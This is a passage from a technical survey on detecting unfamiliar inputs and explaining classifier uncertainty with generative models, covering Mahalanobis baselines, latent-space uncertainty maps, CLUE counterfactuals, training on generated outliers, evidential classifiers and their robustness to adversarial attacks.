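The vectors came from DINOv3, a family of image encoders, and Qwen3, a family of language models. With the largest DINOv3 encoder tested, ReSCOPED had an average AUROC of 0.988 over six pairs of small-image datasets, compared with 0.852 for SCOPED on pixels. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 0.477 to 0.969. But the Mahalanobis distance did just as well, with 0.991 on average and 0.970 on that pair.

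The difference between the two scores shrinks as the encoder grows. The table shows this on a harder test, with images from 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data and images from other classes as the unfamiliar data.

| Encoder | ReSCOPED | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | 0.614 | 0.707 |
| DINOv3 base | 0.834 | 0.797 |
| DINOv3 large | 0.882 | 0.887 |

Results on text were similar. In distinguishing film reviews from other kinds of text, ReSCOPED scored 0.764 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.939 with the smallest Qwen3 model. With a four-billion-parameter model, they scored 0.949 and 0.951.

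So with a good enough representation, the diffusion model gives no measurable improvement over a mean and a covariance. The comparison with pixel-based detectors is also uneven, because these encoders learned from far more images than the familiar dataset contains. The same issue applies to Kim and Yoon's experiment with an ImageNet classifier.

### Telling kinds of shift apart

A user may want to know what is wrong with an input, not just that something is wrong. For example, a blurred photograph might need cleaning, while a new kind of object might require retraining. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that no single number can provide this information. Moving some probability between inputs that share a score changes the data source without changing the distribution of scores. Doing this to the familiar data in two different ways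 gives two unfamiliar sources with the same distribution of scores as the familiar data, so the score can't be used to tell any of the three apart.

The DISC method computes several statistics at 10 to 20 noise levels and keeps them all in one long vector. Most of them compare noisy and denoised versions of the image by pixel error, structure, perceptual similarity, texture and frequency content, and one measures how stable the network's internal response is. When a single score is needed, a standard anomaly detector computes it from the vector. The impossibility argument still applies as long as different inputs can share the same vector, so extra statistics reduce the blind spots but don't remove them.

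With ImageNet as the familiar data, a small classifier trained on DISC's vectors identified the kind of shift correctly 62% of the time, compared with 34% from combining the scores of ten ordinary detectors. With CIFAR-10, DISC's vectors gave 71.3% and the combined detectors 70.8%, so the benefit there came almost entirely from having several numbers rather than from the diffusion model. The classifier also needs labelled examples of each kind of shift. Without labels, clustering the vectors was correct 48% of the time on ImageNet and 51% on CIFAR-10.

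For plain detection on CIFAR-10, DISC averaged 0.826, slightly below the 0.842 for Mahalanobis distance on a classifier's features. On ImageNet it averaged 0.740, compared with 0.653 for the best ordinary detector.

### Adversarial inputs

The experiments above with DiffPath, SCOPED, EigenScore and DUO used unfamiliar data that nobody had altered to deceive a detector. Jaziri and colleagues included adversarial inputs as one of their five shifts for CIFAR-10, altering images with a single step of the fast gradient sign method. Ordinary detectors gave these images scores close to those of unaltered images. DISC's average of 0.826 covers all five shifts, so it does not measure how well DISC detected the adversarial images alone.

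This was not an adaptive attack. Reconstruction error would be an obvious target for an attacker who knew the detector, because it also falls when an image becomes easier to denoise.

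## Sampling a latent space to see where a classifier is uncertain

The detectors so far take their scores from the generative model, but a generative model can also supply inputs for examining another network. A VAE decodes any latent point into an image, so one can move through its latent space in small steps, give each decoded image to a classifier, and record the classifier's uncertainty. This maps the uncertainty over a range of images, including many that no test set contains.

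### Drawing the map

Smith and Gal drew such maps for a classifier of handwritten digits, with Monte Carlo dropout supplying the uncertainty:

1. Train a VAE with only two latent dimensions on MNIST, so that its latent space fits on a page.
2. Encode the training images and plot each one as a point, with a different colour for each digit.
3. Lay a grid over the latent space and decode every grid point into an image.
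4. Classify each decoded image repeatedly with different units switched off, compute the predictive entropy or the mutual information, and shade the grid point accordingly.

Images of the same digit form clusters on the map. Predictive entropy is high along the borders between clusters, where the decoder produces shapes that resemble digits but could belong to either class. Mutual information is low there because the sampled networks all divide their probability between the two classes in about the same way. The predictive entropy of a single image cannot distinguish a border, where the training data include many similar digits, from the outskirts of the map, where they include none.

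Smith and Gal checked this with blends of two digits. Averaging the pixels of two images gives two faint digits on top of each other, while decoding the point halfway between the images' latent codes usually gives a single plausible shape. For one example pair, entropy rose in the middle of both kinds of blend, but mutual information peaked only for the pixel blend. They then measured both quantities on the two kinds of halfway image for 3,000 pairs of test digits from different classes. Mutual information separated the two kinds and entropy did not, though they show only the distributions and don't report an AUROC.

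The test is less general than it looks. In a pixel blend, any stroke that belongs to only one of the digits has half its normal brightness, and these grey strokes alone may account for the mutual information. Smith and Gal also assume that the VAE captures what digits look like; otherwise, the latent blends would be unfamiliar images too.

### Uncertainty holes

The mutual-information map also has dark patches far from all the training digits. These are uncertainty holes, where the classifier is confident about images it should be uncertain about. Unlike latent holes, they depend on the classifier. One point in an uncertainty hole decodes to a meaningless shape that the classifier labelled a 2 with high confidence. In other distant regions, entropy is high but mutual information is low, so the classifier treats nonsense as an ambiguous digit. A detector based on mutual information would miss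 the images in both kinds of region.

Smith and Gal trace the holes to how dropout approximates the posterior over the network's weights. Training fits a simple distribution q to the posterior by minimising KL(q ‖ posterior). This divergence is large if q puts probability on weights that the posterior rules out, but small if q misses some that it allows. So q tends to settle on one peak of the posterior, which is why the networks that dropout samples are so alike. Networks from the peaks that q leaves out would probably disagree with them far from the training data.

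In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong and Burt (2019) proved that dropout has a related fault in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. In some simple cases, dropout cannot make uncertainty much higher between two well-separated regions of low uncertainty. Exact inference did not have this fault in their experiments, so the fault comes from the approximation. The proof does not extend to deeper networks, where some dropout distribution could in principle give the right uncertainty, but they found that training can still produce a similar fault. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) examines the same problem by comparing dropout with Bayesian reference models, both in gaps in the data and outside the training range.

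This makes the borders between clusters harder to interpret, since they also lie between regions of low uncertainty. Dropout might give low mutual information there even if the networks should disagree. The pixel blends are evidence against this explanation, because they also lie between two familiar digits and dropout gave them high mutual information.

Gal and Smith repeated the map with HMC. The mutual information from dropout and HMC correlated across the grid, but in the holes it was near zero for dropout and not for HMC. They used the holes in an attack that needs no gradients. The attack queries the classifier at every grid point, sorts the points by distance from the nearest training image, and decodes the farthest ones with low mutual information.

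Their remedy is to train several dropout networks from different random starts and pool the predictions. The networks are likely to settle on different peaks of the posterior, so they disagree more often far from the data. On the map, the ensemble had fewer holes, and most of the points where a single dropout network was wrongly confident moved towards HMC's values. Some holes remained, but they were smaller than those of an ensemble of networks without dropout. The evidence consists of maps and scatter plots, with no measurement of how much of the map the holes cover.

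Smith and Gal point out that pooling gives a good approximation only if the posterior consists of many peaks of roughly equal weight and training reaches each of them about equally often.

### Manifold MNIST

On real digits, nobody knows the true density of an image, so one has to judge by eye whether the classifier is uncertain in the right places. Gal and Smith built a dataset, Manifold MNIST, for which the density is known:

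1. Train a VAE with two latent dimensions on MNIST, and keep only the latent points of the digits 0, 1 and 4.
2. Put a small Gaussian bump on each of these points. The sum of the bumps for a digit is the density of that class, and mixing the three classes gives the density p(z) of the whole dataset.
3. Draw 5,000 latent points from this mixture and decode them. These images are the training set.

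The density of any image, including one the decoder would never produce exactly, is then an integral over latent points. Gal and Smith estimate this integral by importance sampling. On test images, the estimated density correlates strongly with the latent density.

They trained a small convolutional classifier on these images with HMC and measured its mutual information across a grid of latent points. Mutual information was high where the density was low. The correlation was strong, though they show it in a scatter plot without a coefficient. So the disagreement among the sampled classifiers reflected the density of the images, although none of the classifiers was trained to model it.

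Gal and Smith also tracked the density of images while a fast gradient attack altered them to fool an ordinary classifier. The average density fell as the attack proceeded and was already low while the images still resembled the original digits. This supports the idea that adversarial inputs leave the region where the training data lie, at least for a dataset this simple.

However, the correlation with HMC's uncertainty was measured under favourable conditions. The training images and the grid images come from the same decoder with the same two latent dimensions, so the experiment tests the classifier only on images of the type it was trained on, at varying distances from the clusters. It does not test whether uncertainty also rises when an image changes in a way that this decoder cannot produce, and it uses only three digits.

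### A Bayesian network without adversarial examples

Gal and Smith present their maps alongside a theorem that an idealised Bayesian network has no adversarial examples. They define adversarial examples to include both confident predictions far from the training data and small input changes that turn one confident prediction into another.

The proof is for two classes. Let p be the averaged probability of class 1, which varies continuously with the input. A prediction is confident if p is above 1 − ε or below ε, for example above 90% or below 10%. No training image may carry both labels. The network has to meet two conditions:

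1. It gives every training image the correct label with complete certainty. It does the same for every version of the image that a label-preserving transformation can produce, such as a slightly shifted copy.
2. It is uncertain about everything else. Since p is continuous, each of these images has a ball around it within which the prediction stays confident. Outside all the balls, mutual information must exceed H(ε), the entropy of a prediction that gives one class ε and the other 1 − ε. For ε = 0.1, this is 0.47 bits.

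Now take any input. If it lies inside a ball, the network confidently gives it the label of the training image at the centre. If it lies outside all of them, then

$$H(p) \ge \mathrm{MI} > H(\epsilon)$$

because mutual information never exceeds predictive entropy. With two classes, the entropy can be above H(ε) only if p lies between ε and 1 − ε, so the prediction is not confident. Every input therefore gets either the label of a nearby training image or an unconfident prediction, and neither is adversarial.

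The first condition keeps the theorem from being trivial, because a network that is unsure about everything except exact copies of its training images would be safe from attack but useless. Gal and Smith illustrate the condition with a task from Gilmer and colleagues, in which a network has to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. Gilmer and colleagues found adversarial examples on the spheres themselves, where the data is dense. But a network whose output does not change under rotation needs only one training point from each sphere, because rotation carries that point to all the others. On this account, missing invariances cause the adversarial examples in dense regions, and missing uncertainty causes the rest.

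Gal and Smith stress that the theorem does not show that such a network exists. Read strictly, its conditions rule one out. At the outer edge of the balls, continuity keeps the prediction at 90% or more for one class, so its entropy is at most 0.47 bits. Mutual information cannot exceed that entropy, but the second condition requires it to exceed 0.47 bits there. Requiring mutual information outside the balls to exceed only 0.29 bits, the entropy of a 95/5 prediction, fixes this. No prediction outside the balls can then reach 95%, and the theorem holds for predictions at least that confident.

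The conditions also don't limit the size of the balls. A network that is wrongly confident over a wide area around a training image could still meet the conditions, and the proof would count all its predictions there as correct. The theorem therefore assumes that every input within a ball has the same true label as the image at its centre.

The conditions are also hard to check on real data, because nobody can list every transformation that leaves a photograph's label unchanged. Gal and Smith argue that practical networks capture enough of these transformations, since the networks are confident and accurate on ordinary test images. They consider the second condition the main obstacle, because with practical approximations such as dropout, uncertainty does not increase fast enough as inputs move away from the data.

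### How much of the map comes from the decoder

A map tests the second condition only on images that the decoder can produce. With two latent dimensions, these images form a two-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space of pixel values. An attack that changes pixels freely will usually leave this surface and find images that are not on the map, so a map without holes is weak evidence that the classifier has none. A hole on the map is still a real fault, because the classifier should not give a meaningless image a confident label, however the image was produced.

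High uncertainty on the map is harder to interpret, because the decoder may cause it. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, drew a similar map for MNIST and also found high entropy between the clusters. They attribute it to poor image quality. The encoder maps few training images to these gaps, so the decoder produces bad digits there and the classifier's predictions are uncertain. Smith and Gal attribute the same pattern to well-drawn but ambiguous digits. They found low mutual information there, which supports their explanation, since badly drawn digits should also be unfamiliar to the classifier. But they measured mutual information with dropout, which tends to underestimate unfamiliarity.

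More latent dimensions would give better images. Antorán and colleagues use 20 for their explanations of MNIST digits. But a 20-dimensional space is too large to map. A grid with 50 steps per dimension has 2,500 points in two dimensions and about 10³⁴ in 20.

### Searching for an input the classifier would be sure of

Antorán and colleagues search the latent space instead of mapping it. Their method, counterfactual latent uncertainty explanations (CLUE), starts from an input x₀ about which the classifier is uncertain. It looks for a similar input about which the classifier would be confident, by minimising

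$$\mathcal{L}(z) = H(y\,|\,\mu(z)) + \lambda\,\|\mu(z) - x_0\|_1$$

Here μ(z) is the decoded image, H is the classifier's uncertainty about it, and the last term is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels. A larger λ keeps the result closer to the original. H is usually predictive entropy, but any differentiable measure of uncertainty works, including mutual information.

The search begins at the point where the encoder places x₀. Each step decodes the point, computes the gradient of the objective through the classifier and the decoder, and moves the point a little. The search repeats this up to 35 times. The explanation is the difference between the final image and the original, which shows the strokes one would have to add or remove. For a badly written digit, the result might be the same digit with its lower half corrected.

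The decoder keeps the result plausible. A step in pixel space in the direction that reduces uncertainty fastest also produces an image the classifier is confident about, but that image looks like the original with noise added and is in effect an adversarial input against the uncertainty estimate.

Antorán and colleagues tested the explanations on artificial data from a second generative model that covers both inputs and labels, which let them compute each input's true ambiguity. They combined the ambiguity removed and the size of the change into one score, where 0 is best and 1 is worst. On digits, CLUE scored 0.27 and the step in pixel space scored 0.68. U-FIDO, which replaces selected pixels with values that a generative model predicts from the rest, scored 0.50. On law-school data with only four features, U-FIDO did better than CLUE (0.51 against 0.64), so searching a latent space seems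 to help mainly when inputs have many dimensions.

### Whether the explanations help people

Antorán and colleagues also ran a user study with machine-learning graduate students, using a dataset on law students' grades and another on criminal reoffending. Each question showed one case the model was uncertain about and a similar case it was certain about. Participants had to predict whether the model would be certain about a third case. Four groups of at least ten people answered 18 questions each, and the groups differed only in how the certain example was chosen. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

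| Source of the certain example | All questions | Model certain about third case | Model uncertain about third case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2 | 71.0 | 96.3 |
| Real case picked by a person | 62.2 | 38.0 | 92.5 |
| Real case picked at random | 61.7 | 31.0 | 100 |
| Step along the input gradient | 52.8 | 20.9 | 92.5 |

CLUE's advantage comes almost entirely from the cases where the model was certain. The other groups answered "uncertain" most of the time, so they were right on nearly all the uncertain cases and wrong on most of the others. Judging by the percentages, the model was certain about 10 of the 18 cases, so someone who always answered "certain" would have scored 56%, more than the group with gradient steps. CLUE therefore did convey something about where the model is confident. Antorán and colleagues acknowledge that their significance tests assume independent answers, which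 the study's design may not guarantee, but the difference is large.

In a smaller study, researchers trained a classifier on only the digits 4, 7 and 9, after removing 520 images of sevens that had a dash through the stem or looked similar. They also removed fours with a closed top. The classifier was uncertain about dashed sevens and closed fours. Five students who saw examples labelled as certain or uncertain correctly predicted the classifier's certainty on new digits 67% of the time. Five others, who also saw CLUE's corrected versions of the uncertain examples, were correct 88% of the time. With so few people, the size of the gain is very uncertain, but developers would want to use such a tool for a similar task, finding what is missing from the training set. A single uncertainty score would flag the dashed sevens without showing that the dash was the problem.

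Antorán and colleagues recommend explaining a prediction only when the model is confident, and explaining the uncertainty when it is not. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports this with an experiment that added random noise features to several datasets. For inputs with high epistemic uncertainty, a standard explanation method attributed much more of the prediction to the noise features.

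### Several explanations, and faster ones

An uncertain input can have more than one good counterfactual. A scrawl may be close to both a clear 7 and a clear 9, and CLUE returns whichever its search reaches. Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, developed three variants of CLUE. The first, δ-CLUE, starts the search from many random points and keeps it within a distance δ of the original latent point. Many of the results are nearly the same, so ∇-CLUE searches for several counterfactuals at once and adds a reward for differences between them.

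GLAM-CLUE, the third variant, explains a whole group of inputs. For example, it learns a single shift in latent space that turns uncertain fours into fours the classifier is confident about. After about 18 seconds of training, applying the shift takes 0.024 seconds per digit, about 200 times faster than CLUE, which takes 4.7. The classifier still labelled 98% of the shifted digits as fours, compared with 87% for CLUE, which does not try to preserve the class. The shift also summarises what the uncertain fours have in common, if they are uncertain for the same reason. Ley and colleagues did not test the variants on people.

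The search can also fail. Antorán and colleagues report rare cases in which a bad starting point left the uncertainty almost as high as before. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares several methods on nine datasets, but has no CLUE results for some of them because CLUE found no counterfactual.

### When the decoder makes the explanation

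CLUE's final image differs from the original both because the search has moved the latent point and because the decoder cannot reproduce the original exactly. Only the changes caused by the search give information about the classifier. Antorán and colleagues tested how much reconstruction error matters by varying the size of the VAE. With a small VAE, encoding and decoding an uncertain digit removed much of the uncertainty even without a search, because the decoder smoothed away whatever was unusual about the digit. The explanations then highlighted strokes that the VAE could not draw, whether or not those strokes had made the classifier uncertain. Larger VAEs preserved more of the uncertainty and gave smaller, more relevant changes. A user can check for reconstruction error by comparing the final image with the plain reconstruction as well as with the original.

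Pohland and Tomlin (2025), in *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, measure the effect on more realistic images. They describe their work as the first to use counterfactual images to explain low confidence, though CLUE had done so five years earlier. They degraded images from a simulated lunar landscape and photographs of German speed-limit signs in six known ways, such as adding noise, changing the brightness or including an unfamiliar object. A search much like CLUE's found a high-confidence version for 98% of the lunar images and all the signs. Reconstruction alone, without a search, did so for 89% of the lunar images and 75% of the signs.

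Part of this success comes from how the confidence score is calculated. The score multiplies the classifier's highest class probability by an estimate of how familiar the image is, which is based on the reconstruction error of the same autoencoder that produces the counterfactuals. The autoencoder is likely to reconstruct its own outputs well, which would raise their confidence scores.

The reconstructions can still be informative. Given a 20 km/h sign, a limit missing from the training data, the autoencoder replaced the 2 with a digit from a limit in that data. Searching in pixel space instead produced images with strange artefacts or no visible change, and these seldom addressed the real problem.

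Pohland and Tomlin then asked a vision-language model, Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, to name the cause of the low confidence. It was right about 19% of the time when given only the original image, and 29% to 37% of the time when also given a counterfactual. Most of the gain came from noisy images, where accuracy on the lunar set rose from 6% to at least 73%. On signs with the unfamiliar limit, accuracy was 2% without a counterfactual and at most 1% with one. Fine-tuning the model on examples of each cause brought its accuracy close to 100% even without counterfactuals, so counterfactuals are useful mainly when nobody knows the likely causes in advance.

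### Dividing uncertainty among the features

Most recent work skips the search for a counterfactual and divides an input's uncertainty among its features. Bley and colleagues introduced a method that samples K networks and computes how much each pixel contributes to each network's prediction. A pixel's share of the uncertainty is the variance of its K contributions. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) divides predictive entropy using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for splitting a total among contributors, and extends this to models with several outputs that depend on each other.

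*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error on each feature as the explanation. Reconstruction error contaminates CLUE's explanations when the VAE is too small. Using it is legitimate here because the method also defines uncertainty by reconstruction error, but the explanation then partly describes the autoencoder.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) presents a fact-checking method that explains a language model's uncertainty about a claim in words, by pointing to the pieces of evidence that conflict or agree. This method is also called CLUE, but it does not search a latent space. People found its explanations more helpful than those from ordinary prompting.

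A heat map of uncertain pixels can look convincing even when it is wrong, so the methods need tests with a known answer. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) tested versions of the variance method by making one feature of an input abnormal and checking whether that feature rose in the ranking of contributions to the uncertainty. On a table of wine measurements, the gradient-based versions passed, while two versions based on random perturbations failed. On MNIST, the researchers inverted the colours of small patches, and the altered patches fell in the ranking with every version they tried. The average fall was between 14% and 44% of the original rank, so a patch ranked 100th might drop to 140th.

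The same heat maps were almost perfectly repeatable from one run to the next, so repeatability is not evidence that they highlight the right pixels. The fault may lie in how the method divides the uncertainty, or in the dropout networks that supplied it, if the inverted patches did not make those networks disagree.

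## Classifiers trained to be uncertain on generated outliers

Mapping a latent space can reveal images on which a classifier is wrongly confident, but it does not correct the classifier. One way to correct it is to generate artificial outliers with a generative model during training and penalise the classifier for being confident about them. The generative model is not needed after training, when a single run of the classifier gives both a label and a detection score.

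Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, add the penalty as a second term in the classifier's loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}[-\log p(y|x)] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}[\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p(y|x))]$$

The first term rewards correct labels on the training images. U gives every class the same probability, so the second term is zero when the classifier does the same for an outlier. The weight of the second term is β. An image counts as unfamiliar if its highest class probability is low.

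### Where the outliers should lie

Real images from another dataset can serve as the outliers, but training on them may not help the classifier detect other kinds of outliers. Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about house numbers. Its AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.466 to 0.999, but its AUROC for LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, fell from 0.407 to 0.348. In contrast, a house-number classifier trained to be uncertain about CIFAR-10 images detected every other unfamiliar dataset almost perfectly, presumably because CIFAR-10 is much more varied.

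A toy experiment suggests that outliers are most useful near the training data, which formed two small clusters in a square running from −50 to 50 in each direction. The classifier stayed overconfident around the clusters when trained with 100 outliers spread over the whole square. When the 100 outliers were drawn only from between −20 and 20, it was uncertain everywhere outside the clusters, even where there had been no outliers. In two dimensions, 100 points are enough to surround the data. It is less clear whether the uncertainty also spreads outwards in a space of 3,072 pixel values, which Lee and colleagues present as an intuition.

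They produced such outliers for images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random noise into images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Their version also rewards the generator for images about which the classifier is uncertain. The discriminator pulls the generated images towards the data and the extra reward pushes them away, so they should end up near the edge of the data. They alternated between training the classifier and training the GAN.

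At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, this training raised the share of LSUN images detected from 14.0% to 39.1% for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and from 46.3% to 98.9% for a house-number classifier. Lee and colleagues trained the classifiers only on familiar and generated images, but chose β and other settings using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset.

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) reports that, even after much tuning, this kind of GAN did not produce outliers around the whole edge of the data. The paper's own method gets better coverage by starting from each training example and moving it off the data.

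### Evidence in place of probabilities

Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Classifiers using Generative Models*, also start from individual training images, and they use what is called an evidential classifier. It outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, whereas an ordinary classifier outputs a single set. The distribution is wide when the classifier has little basis for choosing any particular set.

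For each of K classes, the network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ, which is never negative. The rest follows by arithmetic:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k, \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

Here the αₖ are the parameters of the Dirichlet distribution, p̂ₖ is the average probability of class k and u is the uncertainty. With ten classes and no evidence, S is 10, so u is 1 and every class has a probability of 0.1. With 90 units of evidence, S is 100 and u is 0.1, whichever classes the evidence supports.

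| Evidence, with ten classes | Highest class probability | Entropy (bits) | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 3.32 | 1 |
| 90 units for one class | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.1 |
| 45 units for each of two classes | 0.46 | 1.56 | 0.1 |

Entropy is raised in both the top row and the last row, where the evidence is plentiful but divided, but u is high only when evidence is missing. Sensoy and colleagues used entropy in their experiments to match earlier work, so their results do not test u.

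### Perturbing latent points

The outliers come from a VAE with 50 latent coordinates:

1. Encode a training image and draw a latent point z from its cloud.
2. Feed z to a small network G, which outputs a variance for each coordinate, and add Gaussian noise ε with those variances.
3. Decode z + ε into an image x̄.
4. Train one discriminator, D′, to tell moved latent points from the originals, and another, D, to tell decoded images from real ones.
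5. Adjust G to fool D′ while making the task of D easier:

$$\max_G\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log D'(z+\epsilon) + \log(1 - D(\bar x))\right]$$

The result should be an image that resembles a training image in its general content but is visibly wrong. Unlike earlier methods, this one does not require choosing the amount of noise by hand. The generator also makes outliers from every training image, so it cannot concentrate on one part of the data, as GANs often do. However, VAEs produce slightly blurry images, so D may recognise outliers by the blur alone, and the classifier may learn to do the same.

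The classifier's main loss treats each class separately:

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{class }k}[\log \sigma(f_k(x))] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}[\log(1-\sigma(f_k(x)))]\Big)$$

Here fₖ is the network's raw output for class k, and σ converts it to a probability. This formula compares class k only with outliers, although Sensoy and colleagues describe each output as separating one class from both the other classes and the outliers. A second term separates the classes from each other by penalising evidence for the wrong ones on each training image.

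With equal numbers of class images and outliers, the ideal fₖ is the logarithm of a density ratio, and the evidence is the ratio itself:

$$e_k = \exp(f_k(x)) \approx \frac{p_k(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

An image whose density under class k is 90 times its density under the outliers therefore gets 90 units of evidence for that class. An image that resembles the outliers much more than any class gets almost no evidence for any class. An ordinary classifier cannot represent this lack of evidence, because its class probabilities must sum to one.

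Sensoy and colleagues tested the method on a small convolutional network. They trained it on MNIST digits and tested it on NotMNIST letters, then trained it on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on the other five. The baselines were an ordinary network, dropout, a deep ensemble, four other Bayesian networks and an evidential classifier trained without outliers. Both evidential classifiers were much less confident about unfamiliar images than the rest, and the one trained on outliers was the least confident. The paper compares the methods using entropy curves rather than AUROCs.

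They did report AUROCs in a comparison with six anomaly detectors, again with five classes held out. On digits, their method scored 0.965 and the boundary GAN of Lee and colleagues scored 0.966. On CIFAR-10, their method scored 0.775, the best of the seven. Its accuracy on familiar images was about the same as an ordinary network's on digits (99.3% versus 99.4%) and higher on the five CIFAR-10 classes (83% versus 76%).

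### Stronger attacks

The adversarial test used only the fast gradient sign method, with full access to the classifier. As the attack grew stronger and accuracy fell, the classifier's entropy rose towards its maximum on both datasets, as it should. But this attack is not adaptive, because it does nothing to keep the entropy low.

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested four Dirichlet classifiers, including the evidential one that Sensoy and colleagues used as a baseline. They attacked the classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps while keeping the total change within a limit. None of the four detected these attacks reliably, even when the changes were large. In one example, altered photographs of a frog were classified as a deer or a bird, with certainty at least as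 high as for the original. Two of the classifiers had done better against the fast gradient sign method, so success against that attack is weak evidence of success against others.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks produced confident mistakes even though they did not target the classifier's uncertainty estimate. Kopetzki and colleagues then introduced attacks that do target it. They report that these attacks can alter unfamiliar inputs to make the classifier confident about them, and familiar inputs to make it uncertain.

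The area under the precision–recall curve is weaker evidence against these classifiers than their failure to detect the attacks. It measures how well certainty picks out correct predictions, where precision is the share of the selected predictions that are correct. For the evidential classifier on CIFAR-10, the area fell from 0.979 without an attack to 0.102 under a moderately strong one. But the area falls automatically as accuracy falls. If an attack leaves 10% of predictions correct, even a random ranking scores about 0.1.

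PriorNet, one of the four models tested, learns from a dataset of real outliers, and it resisted attacks on its labels slightly better than the others. Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that the outliers acted as a kind of robustness training. Generated outliers might have a similar effect, but the researchers did not test the method of Sensoy and colleagues. They also disagree with that method's aim, arguing that a classifier should keep the correct label, rather than become uncertain, when a change is too small to matter to a person.

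### Whether evidence measures ignorance

The word "evidence" suggests a count of similar training examples, which should grow as the training set grows. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that for a wide class of evidential losses it does not. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the parameters for a familiar input become

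$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{p(k|x)}{\lambda}$$

where p(k|x) is the true probability of class k and λ is a setting that the developer chooses to control how strongly training pulls the output towards no evidence. Since the probabilities sum to one, the total evidence is 1/λ. With ten classes, λ = 0.1 gives 10 units of evidence and u = 0.5, while λ = 0.01 gives 100 units and u = 0.09. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula.

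Their experiments support this. As the training set grew, accuracy rose but the classifiers' estimates of epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. The classifiers' estimates of aleatoric uncertainty varied with the training setting λ, although real ambiguity in the data cannot depend on it. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) also question these estimates in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, where they compare them with a reference distribution.

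The proof does not cover the loss that Sensoy and colleagues use, but their loss has the same problem. The ideal evidence is a ratio of two densities, so drawing more examples from both does not change it. The ratio also depends on the generator. If G placed more outliers close to the training images, the evidence for those images would fall, even though the classifier would have no less information about them.

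Evidential classifiers can still detect unfamiliar images, since a detector only has to rank images by their score. Shen and colleagues compare these classifiers to energy-based detectors, which learn to make the sum of the exponentiated outputs large on familiar images and small on outliers. Consistent with this, a smaller λ always improved detection on CIFAR-10. They conclude that practitioners can use the score as an efficient detector but should not read it as a measure of what the model does not know.

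Their remedy again compares several plausible networks. They train classifiers on different random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of the classifiers' predictions. This network's uncertainty does shrink as data are added, and it was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The method requires training all the classifiers first, but a test image still needs only one run of the evidential network.

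### Outliers around each class

If outliers surround the training data as a whole, the gaps between classes may contain none. *UQGAN* (Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann, 2022) therefore surrounds each class separately with outliers. It first trains an autoencoder that also takes the class label as input, then trains a GAN to generate latent points for a given class. The GAN learns to produce points that a critic network scores as close to the real ones for that class, but whose decoded images the classifier places outside it. By design, an outlier for one class may look like a member of another.

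The classifier has one output c_y per class, trained to be high on images of that class and low on other classes and on the outliers made for it. After a rescaling for the number of classes, Oberdiek and colleagues turn the outputs into class probabilities p̂(y|x). The entropy of these probabilities measures ambiguity, and a separate score measures epistemic uncertainty:

$$v(x) = 1 - \sum_y \hat p(y|x)\,c_y(x)$$

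Suppose two classes are equally common and both outputs are 0.05. Each class then has a probability of 50%, and v is 0.95, which correctly marks the image as unfamiliar. But the two kinds of uncertainty are not fully separate. For a familiar image that fits both classes equally well, each class's examples push the other's output down. If the loss weights real and generated counterexamples equally, which worked well in the paper's tests, the ideal outputs are 0.67 and v is 0.33, regardless of how much data there is.

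Oberdiek and colleagues also reran the earlier methods, so their results are the best available comparison of where to put the outliers. In each test, the familiar data were half the classes of one dataset, and the unfamiliar data were the other half pooled with several other datasets. The table gives AUROCs. Tiny ImageNet is a 200-class reduced version of ImageNet, and the last row is for a classifier trained on real images from the unfamiliar datasets.

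| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, highest probability | 0.971 | 0.725 | 0.677 | 0.615 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.977 | 0.742 | 0.743 | 0.678 |
| Boundary GAN | 0.982 | 0.733 | 0.687 | 0.600 |
| Perturbed latent points, Dirichlet output | 0.978 | 0.860 | 0.774 | 0.847 |
| UQGAN | 0.980 | 0.865 | 0.801 | 0.793 |
| UQGAN with dropout | 0.986 | 0.896 | 0.808 | 0.950 |
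| Same classifier, real outliers | 0.999 | 0.914 | 0.929 | 0.958 |

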